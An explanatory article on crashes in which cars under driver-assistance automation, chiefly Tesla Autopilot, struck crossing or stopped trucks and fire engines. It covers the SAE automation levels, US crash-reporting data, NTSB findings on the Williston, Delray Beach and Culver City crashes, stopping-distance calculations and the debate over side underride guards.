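# Collisions between automated driving systems and crossing or stopped heavy vehicles

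## What these systems are and how they meet a heavy vehicle

Driving automation is hardware and software that steers a car, controls its speed, or does both, for a sustained time. It is now common in new cars. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that millions of vehicles have combined steering and speed support. Cars under this kind of control have repeatedly, and often without braking, hit heavy vehicles (trucks, tractor-trailers, buses, fire engines and road-maintenance vehicles) that were crossing the road or stopped on it. In two well-documented Florida crashes, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, the drivers died when their cars ran beneath the trailers of crossing trucks.

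These systems have failed to brake for trailers, even though a trailer is one of the largest objects on any road. Much of the explanation is what engineers built the systems to do and what they left to the driver.

### Speed, steering and emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind a slower vehicle in its lane. Lane centring finds the lane markings, usually with a camera, and steers to keep the car between them. Either function alone is a Level 1 system, and the two running together are a Level 2 system. *Levels of Automation*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, gives the example of a traffic-jam assistant that combines them on a congested freeway. Tesla's Autopilot had the same two functions in the Williston crash, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's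 *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually called J3016, describes a typical Level 2 highway feature as one that keeps the car's position in its lane and a consistent distance to a lead vehicle in that lane. A truck crossing from a side road is not a lead vehicle, and the term only loosely fits a fire engine parked across the lane.

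Many cars, with or without driving automation, also have forward collision warning, which alerts the driver that a collision ahead is likely, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. J3016 leaves both outside its levels because a warning performs no part of the driving and emergency braking is only momentary. The separation is partly one of definition, since SAE International notes that a driving automation system may share processors and code with the rest of the car. It still matters for reading crash reports, because a car can follow its lane correctly while its emergency braking, which has its own criteria, does not respond to the truck in front.

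### Who must watch the road

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels by how they divide the "dynamic driving task" between person and machine. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. For collisions with heavy vehicles, it is enough to distinguish the levels by who must watch the road.

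| Level | What the system does while engaged | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions | The system, but a person must take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | The system |
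| 5 | Performs the whole driving task in all conditions | The system |

The important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for noticing a truck. At Level 3 the system has that responsibility. It must request help when it needs it and, under J3016, can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without human help.

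A level applies to the feature in use at the time, not to the car. It reflects the duties the design assigns, regardless of what anyone actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver under J3016. The standard's definition of a system failure excludes temporary lapses by a Level 1 or 2 feature that result from the inherent limits of its design. A Level 2 car that drives straight at a trailer its sensors could never reliably detect may therefore have had no system failure under J3016, because the design leaves the driver responsible for what the feature can't handle.

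The term "automated driving system" strictly means Levels 3 to 5. Most of the known collisions with crossing or stopped heavy vehicles involved Level 2 systems, so "driving automation", which covers Level 2 as well, is the safer term. NHTSA says that companies reporting crashes to the government have sometimes filed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the records.

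Level 2 also dominates the consumer market. *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article in the American trucking publication Land Line, reported that the only higher-level system on sale to consumers was Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 Drive Pilot, which was authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada. Level 4 vehicles are mainly in company fleets, such as driverless taxis.

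The operational design domain of a feature is the set of conditions for which its developer designed it, such as the type of road, the speed and the weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It treats the stated domain as part of a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

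The domain affects which heavy vehicles a car will meet. On a freeway with ramps and no junctions, trucks rarely cross the lanes, but they do break down in them. On a divided highway with side roads and driveways, a truck may turn across traffic at any opening in the median. A feature that works only on freeways therefore avoids most crossing trucks but not stopped ones. However, J3016 is descriptive rather than regulatory, so it does not require carmakers to prevent drivers from using a Level 2 feature outside its domain.

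### A truck across the lane, a truck standing in it

In a crossing-path collision, the heavy vehicle moves across the car's direction of travel, typically because it is turning left in front of oncoming traffic or pulling out of a side road. The car approaches the vehicle's side, a long, flat, often plain surface with wheels near the two ends and open space beneath the floor between them. The floor of a typical trailer is about level with a car's bonnet or windscreen. A car that reaches the gap can pass partly or wholly under the trailer, which is called underride. The windscreen and roof then take the impact that the bumper and front structure would take in an ordinary crash. At Williston, the underside of the trailer sheared off the car's roof.

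The truck's movement is also misleading because almost none of it is along the car's line of travel. Even if the truck is crossing at a fair speed, the gap closes at roughly the car's own speed, as it would with a wall. Unlike a wall, the truck entered the car's path only a few seconds earlier and may soon leave it.

In the other geometry, the heavy vehicle is stopped in the lane. It may be a broken-down truck, a bus at a stop, a maintenance vehicle at roadworks, or a fire engine parked at an angle to shield an earlier crash. The car usually approaches from behind. It may have plenty of time to see the obstacle on an empty road, but in traffic another car can block the view until it moves aside.

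Suppose a car travels at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, two seconds behind another car. The leading car swings out of the lane one second before it would have hit a stopped truck. The following car is now three seconds, or about 87 metres, from the truck. Its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, that is about 60 metres. The remaining 27 metres leave the driving system or the driver just under one second to notice the truck and apply the brakes, which even an attentive human would struggle to do. When a truck is crossing an open junction, there is often enough time to react, but neither the car nor the driver uses it.

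### The chain that has to work

Cars sense what is ahead with some combination of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera measures the light arriving from each direction, and software works out from the picture what is there and how far away it is. A radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to many points and so the shape of the surfaces ahead.

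For the car to stop, or for the driver to stop it, a sequence of things has to go right:

1. A sensor registers the heavy vehicle.
2. Software recognises the signal as a solid object in the car's path.
3. Software decides that a collision is likely enough to act on.
4. The car brakes, or alerts the driver.
5. The driver brakes or steers.

In a Level 4 vehicle with nobody at the wheel, the chain ends at the fourth step, and J3016 treats avoiding crashes as part of the automated driving system's task. A Level 2 car has a fifth step, the driver, who is supposed to watch the road throughout and brake for a crossing truck whether or not the car shows any sign of detecting it. In principle, this makes the driver an independent check on the other four steps. The check matters most when the system misses the truck and gives no warning, but it is of little use if the driver has got into the habit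 of looking elsewhere after months of smooth driving. Carmakers try to preserve it with driver monitoring, which measures whether the driver is attentive.

### How many such collisions there have been

There appears to be no official count of collisions between vehicles using driving automation and crossing or stopped heavy vehicles. The closest substitute is a set of US crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use, and it publishes the reports as data files. In a letter to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) called this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened before the requirement began.

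A researcher could work out a partial count from these files. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the data fields in use until June 2025, has a field for what the car hit, with entries including "Heavy Truck", "Bus" and "First Responder Vehicle". Another field gives the other vehicle's movement before the crash, such as "Stopped", "Parked" or "Making Left Turn". Other fields record where each vehicle was damaged. Damage to the side of a truck and the top of a car would suggest an underride.

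The result would be rough. A truck that was "Proceeding Straight" may have been crossing a junction or driving in the same lane as the car. The entry for first responders does not separate a fire engine from a police car, and road-maintenance vehicles have no entry of their own. The reports also have no code for the type of crash, which IIHS has asked NHTSA to add, so researchers have to read the written account in each one. The coding rules of *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated driving systems with human drivers, include a category for one vehicle turning across another's path, but they require the coder to rely only on what the narrative supports and to accept "unknown" as a correct answer. Companies may also claim that a narrative is confidential, and the public version then omits the passages concerned.

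Other crashes are missing from the files because companies don't have to report them. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a Level 2 crash only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Having a vehicle towed away is enough to make a crash reportable for an automated driving system, but not for a Level 2 system. If a Level 2 car wrecks its front corner on a parked truck, the crash doesn't have to be reported as long as nobody is hurt and no airbag deploys.

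Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little or no data back to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. This makes comparisons between brands unreliable. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good remote data may report more crashes than one without, because it learns of more of them. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, found that Tesla had filed more reports than any other company up to July 2024. But according to Land Line, Tesla acknowledged during a federal investigation of its Full Self-Driving feature that limits in its data may have led to under-reporting.

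The reports can also overcount crashes. One crash can appear in several reports, sometimes with conflicting details. The order also covers any crash in which the automation was active, or the driver tried to activate it, within the preceding 30 seconds, so some drivers had already taken back control before impact. When IIHS used the files to study Level 4 vehicles, it discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the incident was not a crash, did not happen on a public road, or happened under manual driving.

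Even an accurate count of crashes would not give a crash rate, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far these travel, and the agency does not adjust its figures for either. The national crash reports alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a car under driving automation is more or less likely to hit a crossing truck than one driven by a human.

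## Two fatal crashes with crossing trucks in Florida

The Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened almost three years apart but in nearly the same way. In each, a Tesla on Autopilot was travelling above the speed limit on a divided highway with side roads and driveways when a tractor-trailer crossed in front of it. Neither the car nor its driver braked. Data from the cars are detailed enough to check whether the drivers had time to stop.

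### Williston, 7 May 2016

The driver, a 40-year-old man, was heading east on US Highway 27A in a 2015 Model S. It was a clear, dry Saturday afternoon, with the sun high behind him. He had left Cedar Key 41 minutes earlier, and Autopilot was active for 37 of those minutes. The NTSB found that the car detected his hands on the steering wheel seven times while Autopilot was active, for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed seven reminders to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime.

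The driver last switched Autopilot on about six minutes before the crash. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a contractor's reconstruction for the agency, he then set the cruise control to 65 mph, the speed limit, and raised it three times over the next three minutes. The final increase, to 74 mph, came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact and was his last recorded action. Mays (2017) noted from the NTSB's files, in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Probe Report Released*, that this increase also restarted the car's count of hands-free time.

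A westbound truck pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer was turning left across the eastbound lanes towards a local road. The car, in the right-hand lane, hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph. The car's data show no braking, no real change in steering and no sign that it detected the truck, even as a stationary object. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to handle trucks crossing the car's path, whereas Tesla blamed the white trailer against a "brightly lit sky".

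The truck driver's actions are less certain. He refused to speak to the NTSB. He first told NHTSA's investigator that he had not seen the Tesla. In a second interview, he said that he had stopped in the median, let another car pass and started again. He said he then saw the Tesla come over the crest of a low hill and judged that he had time to finish the turn. A motorist behind the truck told the NTSB that the Tesla came over the crest before the truck began to turn, and that he thought the car would need to slow down. Data from the truck's engine computer might have shown whether the truck stopped, but the data became unavailable after somebody moved the truck the next day.

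The NTSB concluded that the car driver, who failed to react, was inattentive for reasons it could not determine. Investigators found a laptop and a laptop mount in the car, and the press initially reported that he had been watching a film. The witness saw and heard no video playing when he reached the wreck. The NTSB found no evidence that any device was in use, although damage made its examination of the phone and one laptop inconclusive.

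### How long the Williston truck was visible

The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation, reports that the car driver had at least seven seconds. The figures differ because the agencies measured different things.

The NTSB used the road's profile to estimate how far away the two drivers could have seen each other. East of the crest, the highway slopes gently down to the junction. A standard highway design method assumes that a truck driver's eyes are 7.6 feet above the road and calculates the greatest distance at which the driver could see an object 3.5 feet high. At Williston that distance was 1,132 feet (345 metres), which a car at 74 mph covers in 10.4 seconds. The NTSB used this figure for both drivers because the line of sight runs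 both ways, but noted that the car driver, who sat lower, would have had a slightly shorter view.

In December 2016, NHTSA's investigator took a sedan and a box truck to the junction. He placed the truck in the median as if it were waiting to turn and marked where a driver approaching in the sedan could see it. The top of the truck came into view first, at well over 400 metres. The driver could see the whole truck and the junction together only from about 240 metres (787 feet), a distance the sedan would cover in 7.25 seconds at 74 mph. This appears to be the basis for the figure of "at least seven seconds".

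| What the sight line covers | Distance from impact | Time at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| First glimpse of the truck from a car, measured | 441 m | 13.3 s |
| Line of sight calculated from the road profile | 345 m | 10.4 s |
| Whole truck from a car, measured | 292 m | 8.8 s |
| Whole truck and junction from a car, measured | 240 m | 7.25 s |

These times don't measure how long the driver had to respond to a truck in his way. For part of his approach, the truck may have been waiting to turn in the median, where it would have given him no cause for alarm. Herrera (2018), in *Special Crash Investigations Program*, a presentation of NHTSA's findings, said the driver had more than seven seconds "to initiate an avoidance action", which seems high.

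The truck's movement better indicates how much time the driver had. NHTSA estimated that a loaded truck starting from rest in the median would need at least 6.3 seconds to reach the point of impact. A truck that rolled through without stopping would cover the same distance in 4.9 seconds at 10 mph or 3.2 seconds at 15 mph. The car struck the trailer about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, so the front of the truck must have crossed the car's line of travel about two to three seconds before the crash. A driver who waited until the truck was directly ahead would have had very little time to react.

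### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

The second crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, four minutes before the start of civil twilight, on a stretch of US Highway 441 with no street lighting near the junction. A 50-year-old man was driving his 2018 Model 3 south to work in the right-hand lane, on a route he took daily. A truck with an empty 53-foot trailer was leaving a farm's driveway on his right, intending to cross the southbound lanes and turn north. Vehicle data and video in the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* give this sequence, in seconds before impact:

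- **12.3:** The driver switches on cruise control at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone.
- **9.9:** He switches on Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, which completes the activation of Autopilot.
- **7.7:** The car stops detecting any turning force from his hands on the wheel.
- **About 4:** Another southbound car passes in front of the truck, and the truck then starts across.
- **About 1:** The trailer's brakes come on momentarily.
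- **0:** The car, still at 69 mph, hits the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint. The truck is moving at about 11 mph.

The driver received no collision warning, and neither he nor the car braked. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera and radar never both identified the same object as one to brake for, and that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for only roughly eight seconds, which was too short to trigger a reminder.

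The truck driver slowed at his stop sign but did not stop. He said he saw two southbound vehicles and thought the one in the right lane had flickered its lights to let him go. He also found it hard to judge speed in the dark. The Tesla's headlights had stayed on low beam for at least 45 seconds, so the flicker he described was not a signal from that car.

The evidence that this driver was inattentive is weaker than in the Williston crash. He had been operating the car's controls less than ten seconds before the crash, and his wife said he was vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The lack of force on the wheel suggests that his hands were off it, but it does not show where he was looking. The NTSB relies more on his failure to react at all to a truck in front of him, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much time he had to react.

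### Whether the drivers could have stopped

A car's stopping distance is its braking distance, v²/2a, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts, vt, where v is the car's initial speed, a is its deceleration and t is the reaction time. Suppose each driver needed 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

- **Williston, 74 mph (33.1 m/s):** 33.1 × 1.5 + 33.1² / (2 × 7) = 50 + 78 = 128 metres.
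- **Delray Beach, 69 mph (30.8 m/s):** 30.8 × 1.5 + 30.8² / (2 × 7) = 46 + 68 = 114 metres.

At their original speeds, the cars would cover these distances in 3.9 and 3.7 seconds. Each driver therefore had to notice the danger at least that long before the eventual moment of impact in order to stop short of the trailer. (Coming to rest takes longer, about six seconds, because the car is slowing down.)

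At Williston, the car's driver probably had enough time to prevent the crash. If the truck started from rest, as its driver said, the car's driver had at least 6.3 seconds and needed 3.9. If the truck rolled through the median at 15 mph, the last 3.2 seconds alone were not enough, but the truck would have been visibly turning before then. The NTSB's conclusion that either driver had time to prevent the crash is therefore reasonable on both accounts, though the truck driver's account leaves a larger margin.

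Whether a driver could have stopped in time is much less certain for the Delray Beach crash. The security video shows the truck starting to cross about four seconds before impact, when the car was some 123 metres away. With the assumed reaction time, a driver who responded at once would have stopped about nine metres short of the trailer. That is a margin of three-tenths of a second, which is less than the likely error in the assumptions. A driver who took two seconds to react, which would not be surprising in the dark, would have hit the trailer at about 21 mph.

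The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take "evasive action". This does not mean he could have avoided the crash, but braking could have reduced the impact speed considerably even without stopping the car. The following table shows the impact speed for a driver who notices the truck at different times, under the same assumptions as before.

| Driver notices the truck | Williston | Delray Beach |
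|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s before impact | Stops 5 m short | Stops 9 m short |
| 3.5 s | 29 mph | 21 mph |
| 3.0 s | 45 mph | 39 mph |
| 2.5 s | 56 mph | 51 mph |

The left-hand column shows the time left before the car would have hit the trailer without braking. Each half-second of delay matters because the car covers about 15 metres in that time at full speed. A driver at Delray Beach who noticed the truck a full second after it began to cross could still have reduced the impact speed by 30 mph. He might not have survived, however, because even a slower car can run under a trailer.

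In the Delray Beach crash, partial braking might also have let the trailer move out of the way, but the driver would have had to react almost as early as for a full stop. At 11 mph, the back of the trailer needed nearly two more seconds to clear the car's path. It may have needed even longer, because Heavy Duty Trucking, an American trade magazine, reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the truck slowed as it crossed, blocking the Tesla's path.

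Steering alone would have done little to avoid either crash. At impact, about 42 feet of the Delray Beach truck lay to the left of the car's path and about 25 feet to the right, blocking both southbound lanes and most of the turning lane and cycle lane beside them. The Williston truck, nearly 72 feet long, also blocked both eastbound lanes. A driver who swerved late would have left the road or hit a different part of the truck. Swerving while braking might have gained a little distance, but it risked loss of control.

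The calculation also leaves out what an attentive driver might have done before the truck entered the highway. The Delray Beach truck was rolling towards a stop sign without stopping, and a driver who noticed could have eased off the accelerator or moved a foot to the brake. The trailer had amber marker lamps and reflective tape along its side. However, the NTSB relied partly on footage from the Tesla's forward camera to show that the truck was visible, and it cautioned that the images do not exactly match what the driver would have seen. The finding holds if evasive action means braking that would have made the collision much less violent. If it means avoiding the truck altogether, the finding is plausible, but the driver would have had almost no margin for a slow reaction.

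Speeding removed much of the stopping margin in both crashes. At the 65 mph limit, the Williston car would have needed 104 metres to stop instead of 128. At the 55 mph limit, the Delray Beach car would have needed 80 metres. Starting from the same 123 metres away, its driver would have had 43 metres to spare instead of nine.

### Under the trailer

The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road, higher than a car's bumper and the crumple zone behind it. The pillars on either side of the windscreen therefore took the impact, and the trailer sheared off the roof, as at Williston.

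At Williston, the NTSB found that a marker lamp under the trailer's side rail had scraped the bonnet just ahead of the windscreen. The tops of the car's headrests were at least 3.5 inches above the bottom of the trailer. The driver was wearing his seat belt, but it could not keep his head clear of a trailer coming through the windscreen. He died of head injuries caused by the displaced roof, or by both the roof and the trailer.

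NHTSA found from the car's data that it lost only about 10 mph as it passed under the trailer. It then ran off the road and through fencing before hitting a utility pole, where the airbags deployed 8.4 seconds after the first impact. The NTSB thought the small loss of speed under the trailer was the most likely reason they had not deployed earlier. This is probably not the whole explanation, because NHTSA put the change of speed at the pole at only about 7 mph. But the car's front end hit the pole directly, whereas it had passed under the trailer.

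The Delray Beach car also kept moving, emerging from under the trailer and coasting about 1,680 feet (510 metres) before stopping in the median. The truck driver felt a push against his trailer, got out, and found debris and scuff marks but no car. He told his company that he had been in a hit-and-run.

### Side guards

A side underride guard is a barrier that closes the space beneath a trailer between its wheels. A car's bumper would hit a strong enough guard, allowing the crumple zone, seat belts and airbags to protect the occupants. The Williston trailer had no side guard, and US rules did not require one. European rules require side guards to keep pedestrians and cyclists from falling under the wheels, but do not address car impacts.

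The NTSB accepted that research had shown some benefit from guards built to stop cars, but doubted that one would have changed the outcome at Williston. Testers typically drive a car into such a guard at 35 mph, and the Tesla was travelling at more than twice that speed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the Tesla had about four and a half times the energy it would have had in the test. At Delray Beach the ratio was nearly four.

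This is a strong reason for doubt, but it is an extrapolation, not the result of a test at 74 mph, and it assumes that the car does not brake. Under the assumptions above, a driver who noticed the Delray Beach truck three seconds before impact would have reached it at 39 mph, close to the usual test speed. Even late braking, combined with a guard, could then have prevented the underride, though neither could have done so alone.

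As of September 2025, NHTSA had still not proposed requiring side guards. Congress had told the agency in the 2021 infrastructure law to study them. In April 2023 NHTSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that precedes any draft rule, along with research on costs and benefits. Lockridge (2023) reported in *NHTSA Mulls Mandating Side Underride Guards for Trailers* that the agency acknowledged it lacked information on many of the factors behind its estimates. NHTSA (2024) then sent Congress its assessment, with a review of the comments.

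Trailer/Body Builders' *NHTSA extends review of side underride guard proposal* (2025) reported that the September 2025 federal regulatory agenda still listed the agency as "analyzing comments" and postponed further consideration until January 2026. A later rule on underride guards, published in the Federal Register and effective from March 2026, concerns the certification labels on rear guards and does not address the sides of trailers.

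The Institute for Safer Trucking, a safety group, also petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether trailers without side guards should be recalled as defective. NHTSA refused, citing a lack of crash data, according to FreightWaves' *Feds reject investigation into truck side guard recall*. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Denies Side Underride Guard Petition From Nonprofit* adds that the agency considered the rulemaking a better way to settle the matter.

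### The probable causes

The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash but does not assign legal fault. In both crashes, the first factor it named was "the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way to the car". The Florida Highway Patrol had also cited the truck driver in the Williston crash for failing to yield. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, but the NTSB could not determine whether he was impaired.

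The NTSB cited both this failure and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed in both cases to "overreliance" on the automation. The Williston driver's record strongly supports that description. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, and NHTSA reported from Tesla's data that Autopilot had been active for 81% of the roughly 32,600 miles the car had covered since it received Autosteer. The Delray Beach driver had engaged Autopilot only 9.9 seconds before the crash. In its discussion of that crash, the NTSB called overreliance the "likely" explanation, but its formal statement of probable cause omits that word.

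The NTSB's findings on the two crashes differ most in the responsibility they assign to Tesla and NHTSA. After the Williston crash, the NTSB listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla warned against. NHTSA had closed its own investigation eight months earlier without identifying a defect. After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB again cited the design, and added Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was built for. It also listed NHTSA as a contributor because the agency had no method of checking that manufacturers limit their systems in this way.

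## Crashes into stopped, parked and overturned heavy vehicles

In both Florida crashes, the truck moved into the car's path seconds before impact. Cars using driving automation have also hit heavy vehicles that were already stopped or overturned in the lane. The best-documented of these collisions happened in Culver City, California, where a Tesla hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph without injuring anyone.

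### Culver City, 22 January 2018

At 8:40 on a Monday morning, a 47-year-old man was driving a 2014 Model S to work in heavy traffic on Interstate 405 in Los Angeles. About halfway through the 30-mile drive, he had entered the carpool lane and switched on Autopilot. Because of a collision on the other side of the freeway about 25 minutes earlier, a police car was parked on the left shoulder and a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane, both with their emergency lights on.

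The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's 2019 brief *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*.

| Seconds before impact | Tesla's speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 | 9 mph, rising to 18 | The Tesla follows a vehicle 30 to 46 feet ahead |
| 7 to 4 | 21 mph | It follows a second vehicle, which is slowing, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
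| 4 to 3 | 21 mph | The second vehicle moves into the lane to its right, revealing the fire truck |
| 3 to 0.5 | Rising | With no vehicle to follow, the cruise control accelerates towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 | Still rising | The car detects a stationary object and gives a visual and audible warning |
| 0 | 30.9 mph | The car hits the rear of the fire truck |

In what engineers call a cut-out, the vehicle in front leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one. Adaptive cruise control is particularly vulnerable to cut-outs because, once the vehicle ahead has gone, it speeds up again unless it finds something else to follow. In the Culver City crash, the system behaved as if the lane were empty.

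The driver told investigators that he had set the cruise control to 65 mph, the speed limit, but the car's data showed a setting of 80 mph. The difference hardly mattered, because the car was doing 21 mph and would have accelerated towards either speed. It hit the truck at 31 mph, with more than twice the energy it would have had at a steady 21 mph.

### Whether the Culver City driver could have stopped

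This driver had enough time to stop, although a cut-out at highway speed can leave even an attentive driver too little. Three seconds before impact, the car was about 35 metres from the fire truck, if it accelerated evenly from then on. If a driver again needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have covered 16 metres during the reaction, still gaining speed, and another 10 metres under braking. It would have stopped about nine metres short of the truck. On the same assumptions, he could have noticed the truck as late as 2.4 seconds before impact and still avoided it. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could have avoided or mitigated the collision is therefore better supported here than at Delray Beach.

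The car warned the driver only about seven metres from the truck, which left less time than anyone needs to move a foot to the brake. The automatic emergency braking did not activate. Full automatic braking from the moment of the warning could at best have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

Tesla told the NTSB that this function needed the radar and the camera to agree, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire truck seen at an angle may have such a shape. Radar software also commonly discounts echoes from stationary objects. But the NTSB had no camera data, so it is unclear which sensor delayed detection.

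The owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after a cut-out, "especially" above 50 mph. The crash happened well below that speed. The driver had not read the manual, but a driver who had might reasonably have thought the risk was lower in slow traffic.

Other carmakers' systems had similar trouble. In 2018, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of ten models. According to the NTSB, several models performed inadequately in tests with a stationary vehicle. Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018) also warned that the Model S's Autopilot did so much of the braking and steering that drivers might rely on it too heavily.

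### What the Culver City driver was doing

The driver said he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and was unsure whether he was holding either at the time of the crash. He told a police officer that the car's radio had distracted him. A witness travelling alongside thought the driver was looking down at a phone or similar device. Phone records ruled out a call or text message, but not the use of an app.

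Autopilot was active for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. It detected no hands in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. The driver said he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. The car detected hands by measuring turning force on the wheel, so it could have missed a touch like that.

Autopilot gave the driver no reminder to keep his hands on the wheel during those last minutes because traffic had slowed. At 8 to 25 mph on a divided highway, this version waited ten minutes before giving one. Tesla had reduced the wait to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its brief.

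The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system. It also cited Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance.

### Five other crashes

The table compares the Culver City crash with five others from 2016 to 2023. "Unclear" marks details that cannot be determined from the accounts of the crash.

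| Date and place | Vehicle struck | Car's speed | System | Warning or braking by the car | Driver's action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2016, Handan, China | Road sweeper | Unclear | Tesla Autopilot, by Tesla's reported admission | No visible slowing | No braking, according to police | Dashcam video, police and press reports |
| 22 Jan 2018, Culver City, US | Parked fire truck | 31 mph at impact | Tesla Autopilot | Warning 0.49 s before impact, no braking | None | Vehicle data and NTSB investigation |
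| 1 Jun 2020, Chiayi, Taiwan | Overturned delivery truck | About 68 mph | Tesla Autopilot, by the driver's account | Unclear | Braked late | Video and the driver's statement to police |
| 5 May 2021, Fontana, US | Overturned tractor-trailer | Unclear | Tesla Autopilot | 19 hands-on-wheel warnings and some braking, according to Tesla | Unclear | Video, partial vehicle data, company statement |
| 12 Aug 2021, Putian, China | Highway maintenance vehicle | Unclear | NIO Navigate on Pilot, according to an obituary | Unclear | Unclear | Statements by friends and the company |
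| 18 Feb 2023, Walnut Creek, US | Parked fire truck | Unclear | Tesla driver assistance, according to Tesla | Unclear | Unclear | Company report to regulators, local officials |

Of the six crashes, Culver City has by far the strongest evidence and is the only one in which vehicle data establish a cut-out. In the others, it is often uncertain whether the automation was on, let alone what the car detected.

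The Handan crash killed a 23-year-old man more than three months before the Williston crash. According to CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver*, Tesla first said it could not know whether Autopilot was active because the damage had stopped the car from sending its data. In 2018, Chinese media reported that Tesla had conceded Autopilot was active during a lawsuit by the driver's father. Yicai Global's *Tesla Admits Autopilot Feature Led to Fatal China Crash in 2016* attributes this to a lawyer quoted by the state broadcaster, CCTV, which did not say which side the lawyer represented.

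According to Christina's article *Tesla fatal crash case in China*, on the motor-industry site Gasgoo, Tesla still regarded the investigation report on the crash as incomplete. The article wrongly says that the Culver City crash happened in 2016 and killed the driver, so its details need checking against other accounts. The dashcam video is better evidence, but it can show only that the car did not visibly slow down, not which system was on.

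The evidence that automation was active is weakest for the crash in Putian, in the Chinese province of Fujian, where a 31-year-old businessman died in a NIO ES8, an electric SUV. The claim that Navigate on Pilot, NIO's highway driver assistance feature, was active came from an obituary on a social media account, according to Caixin Global's *EV Maker Nio Denies Tampering With Vehicle Data After Fatal Crash* (2021). InsideEVs' *Nio Shares Drop After Fatal Crash Involving ES8 On Nio Pilot* repeated the claim as fact.

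A friend of the driver released data showing that NIO's assistance ran for 48 of the 113 minutes he drove that day, according to Yicai Global's *Nio Denies Tampering With Data of Model ES8 Involved in Fatal Crash*. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the system was on when he crashed. NIO denied altering any data and said its mechanic had only cut the power to make the battery safe.

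The maintenance vehicle at Putian may also have been moving. One of the driver's friends said that it was moving slowly and that the car failed to identify it, according to 42HOW's *What is behind the NIO accident* (2021), an article on a Chinese motoring site.

After the Fontana crash, police first said that Autopilot had been on, then withdrew the statement. In a correction quoted by Claims Journal (2021), they said they had not made a "final determination" about the car's driving mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself* (2021) reported that the 35-year-old driver had posted videos of himself in the car with his hands off the wheel. The videos are evidence of his habits but don't show what he was doing on the night of the crash.

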